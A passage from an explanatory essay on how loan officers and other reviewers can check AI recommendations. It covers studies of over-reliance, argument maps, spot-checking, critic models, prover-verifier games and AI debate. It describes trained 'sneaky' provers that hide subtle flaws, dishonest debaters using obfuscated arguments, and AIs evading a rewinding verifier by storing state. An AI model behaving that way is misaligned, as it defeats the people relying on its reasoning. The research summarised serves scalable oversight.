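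Each group had only 20 people, but the difference between the results for the logic questions and the Wikipedia claims fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Readers can find a faulty step in a logic explanation using only the question, but those who have never heard of Joe Torre have no knowledge to check the explanation against.

### Discussing the case with the system

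Officers often agree with only part of a recommendation, but they can't express that with an "accept" or "reject" button. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets people argue with it point by point. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit an applicant to graduate study. They first stated how much each attribute, such as the applicant's grades, raised or lowered the chances. The system then showed its own figures, pointed out the disagreements and invited the person to defend or question any of them.

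A simple statistical model produced the system's figures, and GPT-3.5 handled the conversation. The language model also scored the person's argument from 0 to 1 on criteria such as evidence, logic and relevance. The system then revised its view:

`new view = [(1 − U) × system's view + S × person's view] / (1 − U + S)`

`U` is the system's uncertainty and `S` is the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the system estimates that the grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they subtract 5. If `U` is 0.4 and `S` is 0.6, both estimates get equal weight and the system's estimate moves to +4. A weak argument moves it less, but any argument that scores above 0 moves it towards the person's. A bank that used this rule would give more weight to officers who write persuasively, whether or not they are right.

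In the trial, 48 people used this system, 51 saw a recommendation with an explanation, and 54 worked alone. Each person judged four difficult applications, on which the AI was right only about half the time.

| | Discussion | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% (difference could be chance) |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |

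The trial shows that discussion beats a poor alternative, but the discussion group did not do significantly better than people working alone, without AI. The trial also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of other differences between the groups. People in the discussion group had to rate every attribute before seeing the AI's view, and this alone may have made them think harder. The choice of cases also favoured the method, because the AI was right half the time and people lost little by ignoring it.

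### Text or a graph

Arguments in the formats described earlier are easy to show as a diagram. The studies of argument mapping in teaching involved weeks of practice, but a loan officer may get only a few minutes' introduction. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 204 people.

Their system, Graphionale, has GPT-5.4 turn its reasoning for an answer into an argument map, with premises leading to intermediate conclusions and then to a final one. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection. Each box holds a short phrase and shows the full sentence when the user points at it. Users can also open or close branches. The text version comes from the same map and presents the same full sentences under headings and bullet points. Any difference in people's decisions should therefore come from the format, not the reasons.

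Half the design used verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues, and the other half used visual puzzles, in which people completed a pattern of shapes. Each person saw only one kind of puzzle and one format. They answered 15 questions, ten of them hard, and gave an initial answer before they saw the model's reasoning. The screen showed this reasoning without a separate recommendation. In five of the questions, four of them hard, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

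| Map compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the model's error | +18.2 points on hard questions | −23.3 points |
| Accepted right reasoning and rejected wrong reasoning | +5.7 points on hard questions (could be chance) | −16.5 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental effort rating | +0.53 | +0.94 |

With the map, over-reliance was 19.9 points lower on hard verbal questions but not clearly different on easy ones. Participants' comments suggest that the map helped them trace the logic and see where it failed. One complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." That experience is uncomfortable for a user, but it is close to ideal for a bank that wants its officers to find errors.

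On the visual puzzles, the map made people worse at both easy and hard questions. They rejected correct reasoning 18.6 points more often. They also spent less time per question than the text group, 28.2 seconds against 36.7, although they rated the map as more engaging and more helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that turning shapes into boxes of words forced people to translate back and forth, and that the tidy structure made people feel they understood without having checked. Participants asked for marks directly on the pictures.

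In both halves of the trial, people preferred the format that helped them less, so a bank that chose its screen by asking officers which version they liked would probably have chosen the wrong one.

The benefit on verbal questions also depended on how much people said they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who said they enjoy it showed a larger drop in over-reliance with the map, but also a larger rise in under-reliance. Those below the midpoint of that scale showed no reliable difference between the formats.

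A loan file is mostly words and numbers, so the verbal result is more relevant. But the puzzles had definite answers that followed step by step from the clues, and Wang and colleagues note that they did not test decisions involving competing values. A map can expose an inference that doesn't follow, but the map of the loan case will still look sound if a score is 0.8 when it should have been 0.5.

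The overall gain on hard verbal questions was also small, at 5.7 points. The additional errors that people corrected with the map would alone have produced a larger gain, which suggests that they also rejected slightly more correct reasoning. If there were fewer errors to catch, these mistaken rejections could cancel the benefit.

### How a bank could run its own trial

These results conflict enough that a bank should test its screens on its own officers. It could assign them at random to five groups:

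| Group | What the officers see besides the file | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | Shows whether the AI helps at all |
| Recommendation only | "Half the loan with a guarantee" | Separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the reasons |
| Text | The recommendation, with arguments for and against each option | Shows what the arguments add |
| Map | The same arguments as a diagram | Shows what the format adds |
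| Evidence only | The arguments without the recommendation or final strengths | Tests evaluative AI |

A study needs an unaided group, even though that group tests nothing new. Without one, Si and colleagues could not have shown that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and the discussion system of Ma and colleagues would have looked like a clear success. A group that sees only the AI's recommendation is just as important. On the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, unaided people got 24.6% right and people with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, but nothing shown alongside the AI's answer added significantly to the effect of the answer alone.

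The bank can't measure over-reliance unless it knows which recommendations are wrong. Repayment records are a poor guide, because the bank never learns whether a refused firm would have repaid, and a sensible loan can still fail. Planting errors works better. The bank could take the file of a firm that clearly qualifies for a loan under its policy, feed the system another company's revenue figure, and leave the correct accounts in the file for the officer to find. This tests whether officers catch false facts. To test whether they catch bad weights, the bank would need senior officers to agree on the right decision beforehand.

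In the trials described here, between 22% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong. A lending system in daily use should be wrong less often, and an officer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. The bank should therefore expect more over-reliance in practice than in these trials.

**First judgments.** Each officer should record a decision before seeing anything from the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if an officer already wanted to refuse the firm and the system recommends refusal, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it. Over-reliance in the strict sense occurs only when the officer changes a correct initial decision to match wrong advice. Under-reliance occurs when the officer keeps a wrong initial decision despite correct advice.

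However, asking for a first judgment is a form of cognitive forcing. If officers won't have to give one in their daily work, the trial will make the system look better than it is. The bank could ask for first judgments in a random half of the files and check whether the final decisions differ between the two halves.

The evidence-only group poses a different problem because its officers have no recommendation to rely on. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models may argue for both options, and that someone can accept an argument and still reject the conclusion. Le and colleagues dealt with this by counting how often people agreed with the prediction they hadn't seen. The bank could do the same, but it should mainly compare how many decisions were right, and count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

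Results from volunteers may not carry over to professionals. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians made treatment decisions on six complex cases. No way of presenting the AI advice made their decisions significantly better or worse than those of unaided physicians.

### How many judgments a trial needs

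Suppose officers follow half of the wrong recommendations when they see only the recommendation, and the bank hopes that a map will reduce this to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of judgments in each group is:

`n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With `p₁` at 0.5 and `p₂` at 0.4, the formula gives `7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01`, or about 385 judgments per group. Only judgments on wrong recommendations count towards this total. If each officer sees 15 files, five of them with wrong recommendations, 77 officers per group would seem to be enough.

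They would be enough only if the judgments were independent, but an officer who follows one bad recommendation is more likely to follow the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by `1 + (m − 1) × r`, where `m` is the number of judgments per person and `r` measures how alike one person's judgments are. If `r` is 0.2, a plausible guess, the multiplier for five judgments per officer is 1.8. The bank then needs 693 judgments, or 139 officers, per group. Doubling the wrong recommendations to ten per officer would only reduce the number of officers to 108, so recruiting more officers helps more than giving each one more files.

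The strict definition of over-reliance requires still more officers. If officers' first judgments are right in only half of the files with wrong recommendations, each officer supplies 2.5 usable judgments on average, and the bank needs about 200 officers per group.

The table applies the same adjustment, with `r` at 0.2, to the smaller of the groups compared in each trial.

| Trial | People in the group | Judgments on wrong answers | Roughly equivalent independent judgments | Unaided group | Recommendation-only group | First judgments recorded |
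|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, Wikipedia claims | 16 | About 70 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 20 | 80 | 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues, admissions | 48 | About 96 | 80 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, hard verbal puzzles | 50 | 200 | 125 | No | No | Yes |
| Benk and Miller, word themes | About 58 | About 350 | 175 | Yes | Yes | None reported |
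| Le and colleagues, house prices | 101 | 606 | 300 | No | No | No |

None of them reaches 385. Their positive findings still have value, because larger effects need smaller samples. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes only about 91 independent judgments per group. The house-price trial and Graphionale were large enough to detect falls of around 20 points, and both found them. The trials with 16 or 20 people per group were much less likely to detect falls of that size. When a trial that small finds a significant difference, it has often overestimated the size, because a smaller difference would not have reached significance.

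A ten-point fall would still be valuable to a bank that makes thousands of loans a year, but most of these trials would probably have missed it. When they report no significant difference between two screens, the bank shouldn't conclude that the screens work equally well.

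## Checking a long argument one step at a time

Even with a well-designed screen, the loan officer needs a way to tell whether the argument on it is right. The officer may be unable to write such an argument, but checking one is often easier. This is why Fok and Weld hold that explanations help only when they make a recommendation easier to verify. They compare their maze to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick.

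A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose a maze has three exits, and an AI system names one as the closest to the entrance and draws a path to it. The path shows that a person can reach that exit, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest path to every exit. Even then, people would have to trust that no shorter path exists. A loan recommendation has the same form, since it claims that half the loan is better than two other options. The reasons for half the loan can all be true without establishing that it is better than the other two.

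### The reviewer as a fallible verifier

Some arguments have too many steps for anyone to check them all. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can accept such an argument after checking only part of it. It builds on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

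In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser reviews it as follows:

1. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker called Lee has no overlapping sessions.
2. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records.
3. The organiser compares these with the originals. If the requirement fails, the review ends and the organiser does not accept the schedule.
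4. If it passes, an evidence score that started at 1 goes up. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until the score reaches a threshold set in advance. If time runs out first, the organiser does not accept the schedule.

The threshold is `1/δ`, where `δ` is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that the organiser will tolerate. For a 5% chance, the threshold is 20. Each pass multiplies the score by `1/q̄`, where:

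`q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)`

Here `q` is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and `c` is the lowest chance that the reviewer performs a check correctly. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the check catches more errors and the reviewer is more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds. The reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most `δ`, however the model answers. If the model is honest and the score reaches the threshold after `n` passes, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least `(a × c)ⁿ`, where `a` is the lowest chance that the model supplies adequate evidence.

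### An example with 1,000 invoices

Suppose the bank's AI system reports that all 1,000 invoices behind the firm's revenue figure match payments in its bank statements. The bank wants to avoid accepting accounts in which at least 100 invoices have no matching payment. The officer picks invoices at random, and the system points to the payment for each one.

If at least 10% of the invoices have no matching payment, one random check by a perfect officer misses the problem at most 90% of the time. The chance that 29 checks all miss it is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. It stays just under 5% even if the officer gets 1% of checks wrong. But if the officer wrongly fails a sound invoice 1% of the time, a firm with perfect accounts has only a 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, chance of passing all 29 checks, so about a quarter of such firms would fail the review.

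More checks make false acceptances rarer, but they also cause more true claims to be rejected. The table assumes that the officer performs 99% of checks correctly and that the system always finds the right payment.

| Checks | Chance of accepting a false claim (at most) | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 29 | 4.9% | 75% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

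If the system also failed to find the right payment 1% of the time, the chance of accepting a true claim after 29 checks would fall from 75% to 56%.

The bank could reduce these losses by having a second officer recheck every invoice that fails. If the two officers' mistakes were independent, 30 checks would limit false acceptances to 4.5%, and perfect accounts would pass 99.7% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a badly scanned statement could mislead both officers.

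The 1% error rate is an assumption, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can perform such checks reliably. Real error rates can be much higher. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If an officer wrongly failed 10% of sound invoices, perfect accounts would pass all 29 checks less than 5% of the time. Officers will probably do better, because matching an invoice to a payment is easier than rating a video, but the bank should still measure their error rate before it decides how many checks to require.

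### When a single step is wrong

Random checks suit the invoices because the bank is worried about many errors, but a single error can make a long argument fail. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the conclusion depends on one that is wrong, a reviewer who checks 29 steps at random has a 2.9% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to check 950 steps.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict under 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. This is more than the number of requirements because each check picks a requirement at random and can repeat earlier ones. Even a perfect schedule would almost never pass that many checks, so the organiser would do better to go through the list once.

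In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study computations that rely on many separate judgments, for example by human experts. They find that spot checks are enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. If the result depends on every judgment, the verifier may have to check them all. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

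*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of checking more efficient. The verifier returns the AI to a saved state before each question, so the AI can't adjust its answer based on the other questions. In a test where an image classifier supplied the judgments, the verifier needed about 76, while the largest direct calculation needed 67 million. The method still works only for robust computations, and it fails if the AI can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

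The loan recommendation is not robust in this sense, because removing any one of its four arguments in the earlier deletion tests either changed the recommendation or produced a tie. The officer should therefore check all four arguments and use random checks only for the long records behind them.

Some tasks have a check that can expose a single error wherever it is. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, Zhang and colleagues use a random test that catches a wrong result at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Under their assumptions about the reviewer, five such tests limit false acceptances to 3.3%. Redoing the whole multiplication in one go, with the same calculating tool and the same total effort, limits them only to 6.2%, because the reviewer is more likely to make a mistake on the larger task. Accountants use a similar check called a control total. Adding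 up all 1,000 invoices and comparing the sum with the reported revenue exposes any single wrong amount, although two errors can cancel out.

Arguments in prose rarely have such a test, so someone has to point to the flawed step. The reviewer might find it by following a suspicion. Zhang and colleagues allow this but give no extra credit for it, because nobody knows how likely a hunch is to expose an error. If only a fifth of the organiser's checks are random and the rest follow suspicions, the schedule must pass 1,663 checks instead of 332. The reviewer could also get help from a critic, such as a second AI that argues for the opposite answer.

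Questions alone don't guarantee a good review. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another's answers, choosing its own questions and using no threshold. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted the first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test covering many subjects.

| Model answering | Model questioning | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
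|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the weak points. A loan officer faced with an unfamiliar industry could have the same trouble.

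### Judging each step in isolation

A bank could have a different person check each step instead of sampling steps. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this approach, called factored evaluation, on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built a small tree of subclaims and short quotations to support the claim, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

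The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. With the best settings for combining the judgments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With two other settings they reported, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, little better than accepting claims at random. The judges disagreed so widely about individual steps that the outcome depended on how much weight the method gave to the most sceptical judges.

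Judges were particularly bad at noticing missing evidence. With one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked a gap. One claim stated that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that Ebert was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't object that the claim didn't follow from the subclaims, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. An argument graph allows that objection, which is an advantage over Ought's trees.

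Requiring every step to pass makes sense for a mathematical proof, which fails if one step fails. It's too strict for most lending decisions, because a doubtful reason may only deserve a lower score, and lowering the score might not change the recommendation.

### Models that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques. People who checked summaries with the help of a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers' measurements also suggested that models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

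In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code. Their critic models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. This is a good reason to keep the officer involved when a model reviews the firm's graph.

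Later work supports the idea that judging a critique takes less ability than answering the question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. This agreement is weaker evidence if most critiques deserve the same verdict. Even so, an officer who could not have spotted a flaw alone may well recognise it once a critic describes it.

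Finding the flaw is still hard. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to critique each step of its own mathematics as it worked. Its combined score for recognising right and wrong answers rose from 34.3% to 56.1%, a large improvement, but the model was still far from reliable. After training, it flagged 23% of its steps as wrong, close to the 19% that another model judged to be wrong, though it may not have flagged the right ones.

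A model may also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in models' chains of thought, and the models sometimes still reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake. A reviewer who found such a mistake could reasonably reject a correct answer. Fok and Weld describe the same difficulty, in which a reviewer who finds a bad explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch.

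### Models that write for a checker

Training can also make a model's arguments easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training the verifier on solutions from the original model and from the earlier rounds.

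People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solutions as the training went on. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible. The training worked well with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it went badly with a verifier ten times smaller or one as large as the prover.

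The helpful model was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a drawback the researchers call a legibility tax. The training also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes. As training went on, its wrong solutions contained fewer and subtler flaws. People also found these flaws harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the original gap as 60% accuracy versus 80%. They avoid this gap by using one model to solve the problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. In their tests with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary method. They suggest the ordinary method may have done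 badly partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing the proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translated solution may not describe how the solver found its answer. If the solver refused a loan because of the owner's religion, the translator might still write a sensible case for the refusal. Both methods also need training problems with known answers. A bank has plenty of these for arithmetic, but not for whether lending half the requested amount was the right decision.

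### Steps with an answer and steps without one

Fok and Weld draw on a distinction from group psychology. Intellective tasks, such as mathematical puzzles, have an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. Judgmental tasks have no such answer, so the group can only try to agree. Their example of a judgmental task is evaluating loan applications. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave contested judgments out of their model, because its guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false.

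Most recommendations involve both judgment and questions with correct answers. Choosing among the three loan options is a judgment, but many of the steps leading to it can be marked right or wrong.

| Step in the loan case | What would settle it | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell by 30% | The accounts and invoices | The officer, with random checks and a control total |
| The firm made its payments on time | The bank's records | A program |
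| The signed orders cover the instalments | The contracts and a simple sum | The officer |
| Firms with such a fall often miss payments | Records of earlier loans, which give a rate but can't predict what this firm will do | An analyst |
| The scores put half the loan first | The DF-QuAD rule | A program |
| The fall in revenue deserves 0.8 against the full loan | Earlier loans can narrow the range, but the rest is judgment | Senior officers, by comparing similar firms |
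| Turning away a sound firm is as bad as making a loan that fails | No fact in the file | Nobody can check it, so the people who set lending policy must decide it |

A conference timetable or a tax calculation consists almost entirely of steps like the first three. Many medical recommendations combine such steps with value judgments. A doctor can check whether a patient has a contraindication, but can't look up how much discomfort that patient would accept for an extra month of life.

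Even when a step depends on a value judgment, an auditor can pick past applications at random and check whether the bank scored similar falls in revenue similarly.

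## Having a second AI argue the other side

A reviewer who checks a few dozen steps of a 1,000-step argument at random will probably miss a single wrong step that invalidates the argument. A second AI that is rewarded for finding that step could point the reviewer to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer and the judge can only question it.

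### How a debate works

The game has five steps:

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent.

In the loan case, one AI might recommend half the loan with a guarantee, and the other might argue for refusal because revenue fell by 30%. They could then go through the earlier dispute about the loss-making shop until they disagree only about whether the shop's accounts leave out the rent. The loan officer can settle that by checking one entry in the books.

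Irving and colleagues rest their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend a false statement wherever the opponent attacks it, because the opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. In their example, two debaters can see a photo and the judge can't. The honest debater says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The liar says it shows a dog and that the green patch is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green above and below that patch. The liar has to keep inventing details until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal to the judge. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

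If the claim holds, each AI does best by telling the truth from the start, but whether it holds depends on the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes rating a debate design by the accuracy of the answer that most persuades the judge. If that answer is false, more skilful debaters will make the outcome worse.

A short debate can settle a very long argument. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opposing AI picks out a half it thinks is wrong. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, the two AIs disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same method would find one bad step among 1,000 in ten rounds.

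Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is probably much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They present the result as an analogy, since real debaters and judges make mistakes.

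Debate is also useful for testing whether one option is better than all the others, which a list of true reasons for that option can't establish. In another of their examples, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If a better destination exists, the opponent can win by naming it, so the judge only has to compare two places at a time.

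"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, in which a small program acted as judge and had to identify handwritten digits from only a few pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time. A bank that sets up a debate should therefore make the opposing AI commit to an option before the argument starts.

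The original proposal uses debate to train models, which then give answers without debating. A bank could also have models debate each difficult application. Researchers have tested both uses, and the results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

### How debate differs from an argument graph

| | Argument graph | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the points in dispute | Whoever writes the arguments, and later any challenger | The two AIs |
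| Who weighs the arguments | A fixed rule, using the scores | The judge |
| What record is left | Every argument, with its score and links | A transcript of the points the AIs disputed |
| What happens if a fact proves wrong | A program recomputes the recommendation | The judge decides again, perhaps after a new debate |

The record of a debate is short by design. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, the AIs follow a single line of argument, and one that switches to another line loses. The payment record, the signed orders and the guarantor never come up in the loan debate above. In theory, this is harmless, because a strong opponent would have raised any point that could win. But if the opponent overlooked something, it won't be in the transcript, and a firm that wants to contest the decision will have less information to use than a graph would provide.

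In this kind of debate, an AI can win by exposing one flaw, even if its opponent made several good points. This suits a proof better than a loan decision, as does the rule in Ought's experiment that every step must pass. For arguments that combine several weak reasons, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. The stated confidence would work much like a base score. Irving and colleagues add that people often find it hard to judge arguments that combine weak reasons.

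A bank could combine the two methods by adding the opponent's objections to the graph as attacks. The officer would decide whether each disputed argument is sound, and a program would weigh the arguments. None of the experiments below tests this combination.

### When neither AI can find the flaw

An AI can win a debate dishonestly by splitting a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Barnes reported in 2020 that it arose unprompted in debates between people.

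*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a dishonest AI could win a debate. The debate is about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take impossibly long. The dishonest AI says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge the wrong range and lose.

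Something similar could happen with a business forecast. An AI might use dozens of plausible assumptions about customers, costs and competitors to argue that a firm will double its profits. The opposing AI may know that such forecasts are nearly always too optimistic but be unable to say which assumption is wrong.

Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by not splitting claims. The AI must write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation. But having to produce the full argument gives up the main reduction in work that debate offers. For a large piece of software, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works.

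Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes what the opponent has to do:

1. One AI, the prover, states an answer. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of these.
4. The prover picks one and may say that its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

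Suppose the forecast rests on four assumptions. The estimator is sure that one of them is false but can't tell which, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true and the whole forecast almost no chance. If the prover can't tell which one is false either, its best move is to pick an assumption and say that 75% is too low. It will gain 25 points three times out of four and lose 75 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. If all four assumptions are true and the prover knows it, it gains 25 points whichever one it picks. The rewards also grow from round to round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses.

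Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion:

`chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε`

Here `ε` is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and `ρ` is a limit set in advance. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of them would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so `ρ` is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, `ρ` is 20.

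A prover may lose even when it is right if its only argument is less stable than the limit allows. The researchers accept this because the estimator can still defeat false arguments, whether or not they are stable. For example, a case for lending that rests on several independent reasons could pass, but a forecast that depends on every one of its assumptions might not.

The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. The proof's bound on this extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where `q` is the number of parts in each split. The factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

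Guan and Hou were the first to train language models with the whole protocol, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Their paper *When Debate Fails* reports that the incentives can go wrong even when the rewards closely follow the theory.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Early researchers had no AI that was clearly more capable than a human judge, so they gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a short story the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge gave probabilities to express doubt. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where the consultant often obscured the relevant passage.

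In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. After the debates, model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%. The judges became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the honest side more.

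Debate looked less useful when the judge could see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of the earlier gains came from giving judges evidence they lacked, not from helping them reason. A loan officer falls between these situations, since they have the whole file but may not have enough time to read it.

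### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiments with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it only funded research and then gave up.

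Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and one of them had to defend the false statement. In the consultancy experiment, people questioned a single AI that had to defend one of the two statements, true or false.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
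| Questioned one consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% (could be chance) |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
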